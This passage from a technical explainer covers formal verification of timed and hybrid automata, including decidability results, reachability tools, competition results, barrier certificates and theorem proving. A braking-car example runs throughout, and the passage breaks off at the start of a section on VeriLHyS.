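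For larger models, the main obstacle is often the number of discrete states rather than the clocks. Bouyer and colleagues report from their experiments that this number is the major bottleneck and that there are usually few zones per discrete state. Their robotics example is a family of models called funnel automata, which have only three clocks but a great many discrete states. An earlier tool verified small instances but failed on larger ones because of state explosion.

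Clocks, however, make state explosion harder to reduce. When two components act independently, an untimed model checker can often examine one order of their actions and skip the other. But suppose action a resets clock x and action b resets clock y. If a happens first, x is at least as large as y afterwards, and if b happens first, y is at least as large as x. The two orders lead to different zones, so the checker can't simply skip one. Bouyer and colleagues concluded in 2022 that verifying very large networks of timed processes was still infeasible.

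### Putting times into formulas

*Metric temporal logic* (MTL), which Ron Koymans introduced in 1990, attaches a time interval to each temporal operator. The braking requirement becomes

□(detected → ◇<sub>[0,0.5]</sub> braking).

The basic operator is a timed "until". In Alur and colleagues' version, φ U<sub>I</sub> ψ holds at time t if ψ holds at some later time t′, with t′ − t in the interval I, and φ holds at every moment strictly between t and t′. There is no "next" operator, because dense time has no next moment.

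A requirement can also be written as an automaton instead of a logical formula. If it is a finite automaton, a checker can build its complement and look for a run of the model that the complement accepts. This method doesn't work for all timed automata, because some have no complement. For example, a timed automaton with a single clock x can recognise the traces in which some two events are exactly one time unit apart, by guessing the earlier event, resetting the clock and waiting for an event at x = 1. Ouaknine and Worrell note in *On the decidability and complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over finite words* that no timed automaton can recognise the traces in which no two events are one unit apart. Such an automaton would have to store the time of every event in the last time unit, and there is no limit on how many there can be.

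Alur and Dill prove that it is undecidable whether one timed automaton, the requirement, accepts every trace that another, the system model, does. If the requirement automaton is deterministic, the problem is PSPACE-complete. So a nondeterministic timed automaton can be used to model the car, but if one is used as the requirement, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the car meets it.

### The price of exact times

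Full MTL is undecidable over dense time, and the cause is a single kind of constraint, of the form

□(p → ◇<sub>=1</sub> q),

which means that every p is followed by a q exactly one time unit later. With constraints like this, a formula can describe the complete computation of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. The encoding writes the contents of the machine's tape as a series of events within one time unit. However long the tape gets, its contents fit, because dense time has room for any number of events in a unit. The next step of the computation goes into the next unit. The formula requires every symbol to reappear exactly one unit later, except near the machine's read/write head, where the symbols must change according to the machine's rules. Finally, the formula requires the machine to halt. Some trace satisfies it exactly when the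 machine halts, and no algorithm can decide that for all machines.

This encoding fails if the formula can only require a copy "between 0.9 and 1.1 units later". On a long tape, neighbouring symbols are much closer together than 0.2 units, so the formula no longer determines which copy belongs to which original. Alur and colleagues used this observation to define *metric interval temporal logic* (MITL), which is MTL without single-point intervals such as [1,1]. A program can translate any MITL formula into a timed automaton, so checking follows the same steps as for LTL.

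MITL is decidable but EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the formula. If every interval starts at 0 or has no upper end, the problem is only PSPACE-complete. The braking formula has this form, so by this measure its deadline makes it no harder than an LTL formula.

MITL can still express some exact times. The formula □<sub>(0,0.5)</sub> ¬braking ∧ ◇<sub>(0,0.5]</sub> braking means that the next braking comes exactly 0.5 s from now. This is harmless because the formula constrains only the next braking event, whereas copying a tape requires an exact delay for each of many closely packed events. In *The cost of punctuality*, Bouyer, Markey and colleagues later found a larger logic that allows many exact-time constraints and whose model checking is in the same complexity class as MITL's.

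Ouaknine and Worrell showed that satisfiability and model checking are both decidable for full MTL over finite *timed words*, traces that record a finite series of events and their times. Researchers had long and widely believed that any logic with constraints like ◇<sub>=1</sub> had to be undecidable. The formula above ensures that every p has a q one unit later, but an extra q can appear with no p one unit before it. If the trace records only events, a formula cannot refer to that earlier moment when no event occurred then. It can therefore describe only faulty machines, on whose tapes extra symbols may appear, and halting is decidable for those machines. If the trace instead records what is true at every instant, a formula can rule out the extra symbols, and MTL is undecidable again.

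The problem is decidable on finite timed words, but its complexity is *non-primitive recursive*. Its worst-case running time has no bound that can be computed using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. The running time therefore outgrows even a tower of exponentials whose height increases with the size of the formula, so any algorithm is impractical in the worst case.

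### What clocks leave out

The braking automaton does not model the car's speed or its distance from the pedestrian. At x seconds after the brakes take hold, the speed is 15 − 7.5x m/s and the gap is 17.5 − 15x + 3.75x² m. A clock can only measure x, and a guard can only compare clocks with constants. Alur and Dill show that even allowing guards to add two clocks makes reachability undecidable, and computing the gap requires squaring a clock. An MTL formula can contain the predicate "the gap is at least 2 m", but the automaton cannot compute when it is true.

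Engineers can do the physics by hand and put the results into the model as constants, which is where the 2 s braking time came from. But that constant holds only for a dry road and an initial speed of 15 m/s. On the wet road, braking takes 3 s, so someone has to change the constant.

Researchers who need positions or speeds have had to add them by other means. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) added spatial properties to an earlier verification of a platoon's decisions and timing, using a separate abstraction for each of the three aspects. Gu, Seceleanu and colleagues started from nonlinear equations of vehicle motion, over-approximated the motion in discrete time steps and built a UPPAAL model from the result. An automaton that represents the gap and the speed directly needs variables that, unlike clocks, can change at rates other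 than 1.

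## Hybrid automata: discrete modes with continuous physics

A *hybrid automaton* is a finite automaton with real-valued variables that follow differential equations, which can differ between locations. Timed automata are the special case in which every variable is a clock. The idea dates from the early 1990s, when researchers combined state machines, the usual model of programs, with the differential equations that engineers use to model physical processes (Alur 2011, *Formal Verification of Hybrid Systems*). In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) credit the idea to two 1993 papers, by Alur, Courcoubetis, Henzinger and Ho and by Nicollin, Olivero, Sifakis and Yovine.

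In such an automaton, the braking car's gap and speed can be variables, so nobody has to work out the braking time by hand. But while an algorithm can always determine whether a timed automaton reaches a bad state, no algorithm can do this for all hybrid automata, or even for all those with only one variable that is not a clock.

### The parts of the automaton

The definition in Doyen, Frehse and colleagues (2018), *Verification of Hybrid Systems*, keeps the locations (which many authors call modes), guards and invariants of a timed automaton, but lets the guards and invariants refer to any variable. The other main parts are:

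- *Variables* take real values. For the car they are the gap g in metres, the speed v in metres per second and a clock x in seconds.
- A *flow* for each location specifies how fast each variable changes there, usually by a differential equation. The rate of change of g is written g′.
- *Jumps* are the transitions between locations. A reset on a jump can give a variable any new value, not only 0, and variables without a reset keep their values.
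- The *initial set* contains the states in which a run may start.
- The *unsafe set* contains the states that must never occur.

The braking car needs four locations. The clock runs at x′ = 1 in all of them.

| Location | Flow | Invariant | Jump out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | g′ = −v, v′ = 0 | g ≥ 25 | to Waiting when g = 25, resetting x to 0 |
| Waiting | g′ = −v, v′ = 0 | x ≤ 0.5 | to Braking at any time |
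| Braking | g′ = −v, v′ = −7.5 | v ≥ 0 | to Stopped when v = 0 |
| Stopped | g′ = 0, v′ = 0 | none | none |

A run starts in Cruise with v = 15, x = 0 and any gap from 25 to 100 m. A state is unsafe if g < 2, whatever the location. Unlike the timed version, this automaton has guards that refer to the gap and the speed, and it has no constant 2 for the braking time. To model a wet road, an engineer only has to change −7.5 to −5. With that change and the full half-second delay, the automaton reaches an unsafe state about 1.3 s after the brakes take hold.

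A flow can also be a range instead of an equation. In Alur's thermostat example, the designer can specify that the temperature rises at some rate between two constants while the heating is on. A reset can represent a sudden physical change. In the bouncing ball example from *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Krishna and Trivedi, 2013), the jump at ground level reverses and reduces the velocity. Jumps can also carry labels, and automata that share a label jump together. A designer can therefore write separate automata for the car and the pedestrian and let a program combine them, though their numbers of locations multiply in the combined automaton.

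### Letting time pass and jumping

As in a timed automaton, the state changes either in a time step or in an instantaneous jump. During a time step, the variables follow the flow of the current location, whose invariant must hold throughout. After a jump, the new values must satisfy the invariant of the new location.

This run starts 40 m from the pedestrian:

| Time | Step | Location | g | v | x |
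|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | start | Cruise | 40 | 15 | 0 |
| 1 s | 1 s passes | Cruise | 25 | 15 | 1 |
| 1 s | jump (detection) | Waiting | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| 1.5 s | 0.5 s passes | Waiting | 17.5 | 15 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 s | jump (brakes take hold) | Braking | 17.5 | 15 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 s | 1 s passes | Braking | 6.25 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 3.5 s | 1 s passes | Braking | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 3.5 s | jump (car at rest) | Stopped | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

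Other runs differ in the starting gap and in the delay, which can be up to 0.5 s. With a delay of d seconds, the car stops 10 − 15d metres from the pedestrian, so the gap in Stopped ranges from 2.5 to 10 m. A state is *reachable* if some finite series of steps leads to it from an initial state, and the automaton is safe if no reachable state is unsafe. The *safety verification problem* is to decide whether a given automaton is safe.

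A careless invariant can make this problem trivial. Suppose someone adds g ≥ 2 to the invariant of Braking, intending it as a requirement. On the wet road, the run then ends when the gap shrinks to 2 m, because time cannot pass and no jump is possible. No unsafe state is reachable, so a verifier would correctly report that the model is safe, although the real car would hit the pedestrian. Invariants describe how the car behaves, so the 2 m requirement belongs in the definition of the unsafe set.

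### Where a guaranteed answer exists

Whether safety verification is decidable depends on which flows, guards and resets the automata may use. These are the main classes:

| Class | Restriction | A system that fits | Safety verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed | every variable has rate 1; guards compare clocks with constants | a login that expires 60 time units after the user name | decidable, PSPACE-complete |
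| Initialised rectangular | each rate lies in a fixed range; no comparisons between variables; a variable is reset whenever its range changes | a communication protocol whose clocks drift | decidable, PSPACE-complete |
| O-minimal | motion can be complex, but every jump gives all variables new values that do not depend on the old ones | a machine that throws one ball after another from the same spot | decidable if the arithmetic describing the motion is |
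| Rectangular | as initialised rectangular, but variables can keep their values when their range changes | a water tank with a valve | undecidable |
| Stopwatch | as timed, but some clocks can pause | a timer that runs only while a machine works on a job | undecidable |
| Affine | rates are constants plus multiples of the variables | a gas burner that heats two tanks in turn | undecidable |

The water tank example comes from Henzinger and colleagues. Depending on the valve, the level falls at 2 to 4 cm/s or rises at 1 to 3 cm/s. The system is rectangular but not initialised, because opening the valve changes the rate without resetting the level.

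In the gas burner model from Doyen and colleagues, the first tank's temperature changes at a rate of 2 − 0.01T₁ + 0.005T₂ while the burner heats it, where T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of the first and second tanks. The rate falls as the first tank warms and rises as the second tank warms, so the two temperatures have to be analyzed together.

Initialised rectangular automata are decidable because a program can translate them into timed automata. A variable that always runs at rate 2 is equivalent to a clock if we halve every constant it is compared with. If the rate can be anything from 0.98 to 1.02, the translation uses two variables, one for the original's lowest possible value and one for its highest, and rescales both. A guard such as x ≤ 10 then becomes a test on the lowest value, and if the highest is above 10, the jump lowers it to 10. An automaton with n variables becomes a timed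 automaton with 2n + 1 clocks. If the car's clock drifted within this range, its half-second limit could last up to 0.5 / 0.98 ≈ 0.51 s, which would leave a gap of about 2.35 m.

This translation needs the reset. Suppose a variable runs at rate 2 and then at rate 1 without being reset. The equivalent clock holds half the variable's value before the change and the full value afterwards, so the timed automaton would have to double the clock when the rate changes, which it cannot do. Resetting the variable at each rate change avoids this because the clock's new value no longer depends on its old one.

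O-minimal automata allow much richer motion but restrict jumps more. The name comes from logic, where a theory is o-minimal if every set of real numbers its formulas can define consists of finitely many points and intervals. Polynomials meet this condition, but a sine wave running forever does not, because it crosses zero infinitely often. Lafferriere, Pappas and Sastry (2000), in *O-Minimal Hybrid Systems*, prove that the states of such an automaton always fall into finitely many groups, which a checker can use in place of individual states, as it uses regions for a timed automaton. Brihaye and Michaux (2005) obtain the same result by separating the continuous part from the discrete one. Since a jump discards all the old values, each location can be analysed independently of the others.

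### Storing a counter in a clock

The proof that rectangular automata are undecidable uses *two-counter machines*, which are programs with two counters, each holding a non-negative whole number. Their instructions add 1, subtract 1, or go to a different line depending on whether a counter is 0. These machines can carry out any computation. Mitra's *Reachability analysis* gives a seven-instruction program that multiplies 2 by 3. Marvin Minsky proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it halts.

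Henzinger and colleagues show how to build a hybrid automaton that simulates any given counter machine. A clock c with value 2/2ⁿ represents a counter with value n, so counter values of 0, 1 and 2 become clock values of 2, 1 and 0.5. Adding 1 to the counter means halving the clock's value, and subtracting 1 means doubling it. A guard tests whether the counter is zero by checking whether c = 2.

To halve c, the automaton uses one more variable, z, which can run at rate 1 or 2. The calculation takes two rounds of 4 s, timed by another clock. Here the counter goes from 1 to 2, and the last two columns show the values after each event:

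| Time | Event | c | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | first round begins, with z′ = 1 | 1 | not yet used |
| 3 s | c reaches 4, and the automaton resets c and z to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 s | second round begins, with z′ = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 7.5 s | z reaches 8, and the automaton resets c to 0 | 0 | no longer needed |
| 8 s | second round ends | 0.5 | no longer needed |

The first round copies c into z. In the second, z increases to 8 at twice the rate, so c restarts half a second before the end instead of a whole second. Using rate 2 in the first round and rate 1 in the second doubles c instead. Meanwhile, a clock d stores the other counter. The automaton resets d to 0 each time d reaches 4, so d ends every round with the value it had at the start.

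The calculation works only because z keeps its value when its rate changes at 4 s. An initialised automaton would assign z a new value at that moment, and the copy of c would be lost.

The last step is to mark the location for the machine's halt instruction as unsafe. The automaton then reaches an unsafe state exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that decided safety for all rectangular automata would also decide halting for all two-counter machines, which is impossible. The automaton's variables stay within a small range, however large the counters become. Like the proof for MTL, this proof relies on dense time, which allows a number to be halved any number of times.

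Henzinger and colleagues extend the proof to any two different rates, including 1 and 0, so adding a single stopwatch to a timed automaton makes the problem undecidable. If the automaton can compare variables with each other, one variable with a constant rate other than 1 also makes it undecidable. Reachability can be undecidable even for deterministic systems. Krishna and Trivedi describe systems that divide space into finitely many regions and move in a fixed direction at a fixed speed in each, so that every starting point has only one possible future. Reachability for these systems is decidable with two variables but undecidable with three.

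### The braking car on this map

The braking car lies outside all three decidable classes in the table. The gap changes at the rate −v, which depends on another variable, so the automaton is neither timed nor rectangular. O-minimal automata allow its polynomial motion, but they don't allow the gap and speed to keep their values when the brakes take hold. The automaton is affine, and no algorithm gives the right answer for every affine automaton.

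Still, this particular car is easy to prove safe. If braking starts d seconds after detection, the gap after t seconds of braking is 25 − 15d − 15t + 3.75t² metres. The gap is smallest at d = 0.5 and t = 2, where it is 2.5 m. If a class of problems is undecidable, any program will fail on some member of the class, by giving a wrong answer or never halting. A particular member may still be solvable, but solving it does not provide a method for the rest. If an engineer changes the controller, someone may have to find a new proof, with no guarantee that a program can do it.

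A problem can also belong to several classes, and a narrower one may be decidable. *Verification of Bounded Discrete Horizon Hybrid Automata* covers automata whose motion is definable in an o-minimal theory and whose number of jumps has an upper limit. Variables may keep their values in a jump. These automata again have finitely many groups of equivalent states, and a program can compute the groups if the underlying theory is decidable. The braking car appears to fit, since it never makes more than three jumps and its motion is polynomial. Its safety comes down to one question in the arithmetic of real numbers:

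Are there d and t, with 0 ≤ d ≤ 0.5 and 0 ≤ t ≤ 2, such that 25 − 15d − 15t + 3.75t² < 2?

The logician Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can answer every question of this type, however many variables it has. Casagrande, Piazza and Mishra use his result to decide reachability for a class of automata that have polynomial constraints but no finite grouping of states.

Small changes to the model can remove this guarantee. If the car drives on after stopping and may meet any number of pedestrians, the number of jumps has no limit. If the model includes air resistance proportional to speed, the solution contains an exponential function, and it is not known whether real arithmetic with exponentials is decidable.

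The same physical system can also have models on both sides of the boundary. Krishna and Trivedi model a small factory with timers that pause while a job is waiting, which makes the model a stopwatch automaton. They point out that the timers could instead run all the time, which would make it a timed automaton. The braking car likewise has a timed model, if someone works out the braking time by hand.

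The car is not a *linear hybrid automaton*, even though all its equations are linear differential equations. As Alur explains, the term refers to automata whose rates satisfy linear constraints with constant bounds, such as x′ = y′ and 1 ≤ x′ ≤ 2. A rate that depends on the value of a variable, such as g′ = −v, is not allowed. This restriction lets a program compute exactly which states the automaton reaches in one step. By repeating the computation, the program will eventually find an unsafe state if one is reachable, but it may run forever if the automaton is safe. With linear differential equations, even one time step can produce a set that is hard to represent, such as the exponential curve that x′ = x produces from x = 1.

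### Sets that a computer can represent

Some textbook definitions let the initial set, the invariants and the other conditions be any sets of real values. Doyen and colleagues call this a frequent misconception, because no verifier can work with such a definition. There are uncountably many sets of real numbers but only countably many finite input files, so most sets cannot be described in any input file.

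A finite description is not always enough either. If a verifier finds that the automaton reaches an unsafe state from a particular starting point, it must then check whether that point is in the initial set, and for some sets no program can do this. Doyen and colleagues give the example of the Mandelbrot set, which has a very short definition, but membership in it is undecidable even in a strong model of computation with real numbers. Their definition of a hybrid automaton therefore requires every condition to be a combination of polynomial equations and inequalities with rational coefficients. The car's conditions, such as g < 2 and x ≤ 0.5, all have this form.

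### Time limits and imprecision

The car stops within 2.5 s of detection, but a time limit does not make verification decidable for rectangular automata in general. Doyen and colleagues report that it is still undecidable whether such an automaton can reach an unsafe state within a given time. A time limit does not bound the number of jumps, because an automaton can make any number of them within a second. The problem becomes decidable for rectangular automata in which no variable ever both rises and falls. Stopwatches meet this condition, but the water tank does not. The result does not cover the car either, because although its gap and speed only fall, the gap's flow is not rectangular.

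Another idea is to give up exactness. The counter proof stores the number 50 as a clock value of 2/2⁵⁰, which is less than two quadrillionths of a second, too small for any physical clock to measure. Researchers have therefore studied *perturbed semantics*, in which the variables may drift slightly from the exact solution, so a run becomes a narrow tube of possible runs. This drift could blur the stored counters and make the problem decidable. According to Doyen and colleagues, this works for some versions, but the problem mostly remains undecidable for rectangular automata.

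Perturbation can also make a safe car unsafe, because the tube over-approximates the exact run. With a required gap of 2 m, the car has half a metre to spare and remains safe if the drift is small enough. If the required gap were 2.5 m, the exact car would only just satisfy it, and any drift that let the car travel further would make it unsafe.

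## How hybrid systems are verified when no exact algorithm exists

No program can decide safety for every affine automaton, the class that includes the braking car, so verification tools are designed to be sound, but they sometimes return "unknown" or run out of time. A tool can compute a set that contains every state the car can reach, search for a function that separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones, or help a person build a logical proof.

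### Moving whole sets of states forward

A simulation follows one run. *Reachability analysis* applies the same kinds of step, letting time pass and jumping, to whole sets of states. For the car, it can begin at detection, with a gap of 25 m and a speed of 15 m/s. The brakes may take hold at any moment in the next half second, so the gap when braking begins can be anywhere from 17.5 to 25 m.

Suppose a simple tool moves this set forward in steps of 0.5 s and stores only a lower and an upper bound for each variable. In the first step, the car's speed falls from 15 to 11.25 m/s. To include every run, the tool uses the highest speed, 15 m/s, for the whole step and subtracts 7.5 m from the smallest gap, although the car actually travels only 6.56 m.

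| Time since brakes took hold | Speed | Smallest gap, exact | Smallest gap, computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 15 m/s | 17.5 m | 17.5 m |
| 0.5 s | 11.25 m/s | 10.94 m | 10 m |
| 1 s | 7.5 m/s | 6.25 m | 4.38 m |
| 1.5 s | 3.75 m/s | 3.44 m | 0.63 m |
| 2 s | 0 m/s | 2.5 m | −1.25 m |

The computed set includes a collision that cannot happen, so the tool has to return "unknown". The error adds up to 3.75 m over the four steps and shrinks in proportion to the step length. With 40 steps of 0.05 s, the error is 0.375 m, so the smallest computed gap is 2.125 m, which proves the car safe.

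Tools for linear differential equations are more precise than this. They can move a set of states forward by a fixed time exactly, by multiplying it by a matrix, so most of their error comes from covering the times between steps, from uncertain inputs and from simplifying the sets. Simplification alone can make the result too imprecise to use. For example, suppose the states form a square and each step rotates it by 45°. An upright box around the rotated square has sides 1.41 times as long. If the tool starts each step from the previous box, the sides grow by that factor every time. After eight steps, the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times too wide.

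With nonlinear equations, a tool typically replaces the flow with a simpler one and adds a bound on the difference. A larger set needs a larger bound, which makes the next set larger still. Results from ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" in which developers run their tools on shared problems without a ranking, show how much this can matter. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto et al., 2025) describes a seven-variable model of enzyme reactions. When the uncertainty in the starting values was ten times larger, the tool DynIbex took 1,942 s instead of 12 s, and its final range for one variable widened from 0.01 to 2.07. JuliaReach took about 5 s in both cases, with a final range of 0.031 in the harder one. It represents sets by *Taylor models*, polynomials with an error interval attached. So does Flow*, a well-known tool that last appears in this series of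 reports in the *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (2020).

Verification sometimes requires experts to intervene. For a pair of coupled oscillators, the developers of CORA, a reachability toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, had to split the starting set into 13 parts and insert two artificial guards to keep the computed set from growing uncontrollably.

### Storing a set with many variables

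The car has only a few variables, so almost any way of storing its reachable set would work, but the choice matters a great deal for systems with more variables.

A *polyhedron* is a set described by linear inequalities. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces but 2ⁿ corners, so with 50 variables, a tool that uses the corners would have to store over 10<sup>15</sup> of them.

A *zonotope* is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding each of a list of vectors, called generators, with any weight from −1 to 1. When the car starts braking, its possible gaps and speeds form a zonotope with centre (21.25, 15) and the single generator (3.75, 0). Two seconds later the centre is (6.25, 0) and the generator is the same, which gives the correct gap range of 2.5 to 10 m.

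A *support function* specifies how far a set extends in any given direction. To check the 2 m requirement, a tool only has to evaluate this function in the direction in which the gap shrinks.

| Representation | What the tool stores | Rough cost of a linear time step with n variables | Difficult operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyhedron | faces, corners or both | up to 2ⁿ corners, even for a box | adding uncertain inputs |
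| Zonotope | a centre and p generators | p × n² | intersecting with a guard |
| Support function | the extent in m directions | m × n² | intersecting with a guard |

Uncertain inputs add generators to a zonotope at every step, so tools merge some of them once there are too many, which makes the set slightly larger.

The 2026 competition shows how far support functions scale. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) includes a model of heat spreading through a block, with one variable per mesh point. CORA took 3 s for 1,000 variables, 22 s for 8,000 and 1,193 s for 125,000. Neither of the two competing tools solved the version with a million variables, for which storing the full matrix would take eight terabytes. The problem is unusually easy for its size, since it has no jumps or uncertain inputs and the requirement concerns a single temperature.

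Developers often tune their tools for known problems, so Althoff and colleagues regard randomly generated problems as the better guide to practical use. CORA solved a random problem with 5,000 variables in 27 s, while JuliaReach had no result for those with 500 or more. But on a 51-variable vehicle powertrain, JuliaReach took 0.009 s and CORA took 227 s.

Fewer tools now compete in this category. *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (Althoff, Ábrahám and colleagues, 2021) presented results for four tools, including SpaceEx, which made support functions popular for hybrid systems. By 2026 only CORA and JuliaReach remained, though many tools still read SpaceEx's file format.

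### Why guards are expensive

The states in a set usually reach a guard at different times. Depending on the delay, the braking car stops 2 to 2.5 s after detection. With steps of 0.05 s, about ten of the computed sets contain states that can jump to Stopped. The tool has to intersect each of these sets with the guard and then either merge the pieces, which adds states that no run reaches, or follow each piece separately, which multiplies the work at every later jump.

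A spacecraft docking problem in the 2026 competition has only four continuous variables besides time, but its difficulty depends heavily on the guard that determines when the spacecraft aborts its approach. If the spacecraft aborts after exactly 120 minutes, CORA proves it safe in 11 s. If it may abort at any time in the first 240 minutes, CORA takes 239 s, and JuliaReach, which took about 1 s for the fixed time, has no result. Ariadne, another reachability tool, could not finish a nonlinear version in 2025 because the guard split its sets into too many branches.

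The number of jumps matters less than this spread. Another 2026 problem models an electric motor that presses a brake caliper against the disc of a car wheel. Its controller acts every 0.1 ms, so it makes 1,001 jumps within the 0.1 s time limit. JuliaReach verified it in 0.1 s and CORA in 23 s, because a clock triggers the jumps and all states jump together.

### Why most tools check only bounded safety

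Each step takes computing time and may enlarge the set, so a reachability tool normally stops at a time limit chosen in advance, and its proof covers only that period. However, if a newly computed set lies entirely inside the sets the tool has already explored, further steps can't add anything, and the result holds for all time. The braking car reaches this point as soon as it stops, because nothing changes in Stopped. For a system that keeps moving, over-approximation often prevents this, since the computed sets may keep growing when the true ones do not.

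In the 2026 linear category, only one proof covered unlimited time, and it was for a platoon of three vehicles that sometimes lose radio contact. The CORA developers enlarged the reachable set at 50 s by 1 per cent and checked that the platoon re-entered it, which completed the proof in 162 s.

Other tools limit the number of jumps. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Bu, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) covers linear hybrid automata, whose rates have constant bounds. For a cruise-control system with eight cars and 256 locations, BACH checked all runs of up to 30 jumps in about 1 s. SAT-Reach, which is built for the richer affine class, took 275 s for five cars and three jumps. These times are consistent with the expected tradeoff between expressiveness and speed, but they are weak evidence because they come from the developers' own machines, and *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger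 and Ladner, 2026) lists no tool from this category among those whose results were repeated.

A time limit also rules out verifying liveness properties, because a finite part of a run cannot show that the robot will keep returning to its charger forever.

### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* is a function B of the state that is at most 0 wherever the system starts and positive wherever it is unsafe. If no run can take B from 0 or below to above 0, the system is safe. Battista and Tonetta, in *Deriving Liveness Properties of Hybrid Systems from Reachable Sets and Lyapunov-like Certificates*, give two conditions that guarantee this:

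- Wherever B = 0, the flow makes B decrease.
- No jump leads from a state with B ≤ 0 to one with B > 0.

For the car in Braking, one such function is

B = v²/15 + 0.02v + 2 − g.

Braking starts with v = 15 and a gap of at least 17.5 m, so B is at most 15 + 0.3 + 2 − 17.5 = −0.2. In an unsafe state, g is below 2 and v is not negative, so B is positive. The rate of change of B is

(2v/15 + 0.02) × (−7.5) + v = −v − 0.15 + v = −0.15,

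which is negative everywhere. The car therefore stays safe for as long as it brakes, and in Stopped the gap no longer changes.

The term 0.02v is needed only because the condition requires B to decrease strictly. Without it, B's rate of change would be 0. The function also works for any car that brakes harder than 7.5 m/s², since B then falls faster. On the wet road no barrier certificate exists, because the car can hit the pedestrian.

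This proof holds for unlimited time and doesn't require time steps or a solution to the differential equations. The difficulty is finding B. A common method is to fix the form of the function, such as a quadratic polynomial, and use a numerical optimiser to find suitable coefficients. Rounding errors could make the result invalid, so an *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints has a solution, then checks the conditions exactly. If the search fails, the car might be unsafe, or it might just need a more complicated function.

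### Proof in differential dynamic logic

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, Platzer's logic in which a formula contains the system as well as the requirement. For the car's braking phase the formula is

g ≥ 17.5 ∧ v = 15 → [{g′ = −v, v′ = −7.5 & v ≥ 0}] (g ≥ 2).

The part before the arrow describes the possible starting states. The braces contain the flow, followed by the invariant of the location. The square brackets mean "after every run of this". Since a run of the flow may end at any moment, the formula requires a gap of at least 2 m throughout the braking. A complete controller has the general form

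start → [(control; motion)*] safe,

where the star means that the program in parentheses can repeat any number of times.

One way to prove the braking formula is to solve the equations, which is easy here but impossible for many systems. A *differential invariant* avoids this. It is a condition that holds at the start and that the flow can't make false. For the car it is

g − v²/15 ≥ 2.5.

At the start, the left side is at least 17.5 − 15 = 2.5. Its rate of change is −v + v = 0, so it never falls. Since v²/15 is never negative, g is always at least 2.5.

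The same proof works with symbols in place of numbers. For a deceleration b, the quantity g − v²/(2b) stays constant, so the gap never falls below 2 m if it is at least 2 + v²/(2b) when the brakes take hold. The required gap is 17 m on a dry road, and the car has 17.5 m. On a wet road the required gap is 24.5 m, which the car may not have after the delay. A reachability tool would need a new computation for each road.

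In the 2025 competition, this approach was by far the fastest on a chemical reaction in which the three concentrations always add up to the same total. Reachability tools took between 69 s and 6,287 s to bound the total to within 0.00001 over 40 s. KeYmaera X proved in 0.5 s that the total never changes, because the three rates of change add up to zero. Its proof holds for all values of the constants and for unlimited time.

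When no such invariant is available, the prover does much worse. For the enzyme model, KeYmaera X needed 229 s and 23 million proof steps to cover the first 0.1 of 20 time units. Geretti and colleagues also report that KeYmaera X's developers had formalised the spacecraft docking problem but not yet proved it.

In the competition's driving problem, a car follows a planned path despite measurement errors and disturbances. The tools that reported success did not all prove the same thing. KeYmaera X took 27 s but proved only that the steering and acceleration commands stay within their limits. CORA (150 s) and DynIbex (357 s) also checked for collisions. JuliaReach (168 s) reported success too, but its result is weaker because it treated the disturbances as constant.

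The logic's best-known application in aviation is to ACAS X, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to warn pilots of an impending mid-air collision and advise them to climb or descend. ACAS X looks up its advice in large precomputed tables. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) uses the prover KeYmaera to establish from which positions and speeds a given piece of advice is safe, assuming straight horizontal flight and a pilot who follows the advice as expected. Jeannin and colleagues then compared these regions with the tables of the version under development at the time, and found situations in which ACAS X gave advice that the proof did not show to be safe. Such advice need not lead to a collision, because ACAS X can change it a moment later.

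### From certificates to temporal logic: VeriLHyS

These methods mainly prove safety. VeriLHyS, a tool presented at the TACAS conference in 2026, combines them to prove any LTL property of a hybrid automaton. Battista, Tonetta and Zampedri, in *VeriLHyS*, describe it as the first tool to do this automatically for systems with differential equations. The flows must be linear or polynomial. The predicates in a formula can be locations, or regions defined by combinations of polynomial inequalities such as g ≥ 2.

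The tool first collects regions from the formula and the initial condition, and the user can add others. It then searches for functions that restrict how the system can move. Besides barrier functions, it uses *Lyapunov-like functions*, which are never negative and tend to 0 along every run that stays in certain locations, and *descent functions*, which keep decreasing faster than some fixed rate. It also generates new regions where the Lyapunov-like function is at most a, for various values of a.

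Next, VeriLHyS builds a *finite abstraction*, a state-transition system with one true-or-false variable for each region and each location. An SMT solver works out which combinations can occur and which can follow one another. The abstraction over-approximates the automaton and usually allows many impossible runs. To exclude these, the tool translates what it knows about the continuous motion into LTL constraints:

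| Source | Constraint it provides |
|---|---|
| Lyapunov-like or descent function | The system cannot stay in the relevant locations forever and keep returning to a given region |
| Barrier function | Once in one region, the system cannot enter another unless it first leaves the relevant locations |
| Reachable sets, computed by CORA | From a given region, the system passes through certain others in order |

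Finally, the model checker nuXmv checks whether the abstraction satisfies

(γ₁ ∧ γ₂ ∧ … ∧ γₖ) → φ,

where φ is the requirement and the γs are the constraints. If it does, VeriLHyS returns "true", and the requirement holds for the original automaton. Otherwise it returns "unknown", because the counterexample may be a run that only the abstraction allows.

The three-state braking controller needed a fairness constraint to exclude endless braking. In the hybrid automaton, the speed is a descent function because in Braking it falls by 7.5 m/s every second and cannot go below 0. The resulting LTL constraint also excludes endless braking but, unlike the fairness constraint, it has a proof.

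### What VeriLHyS can and cannot prove

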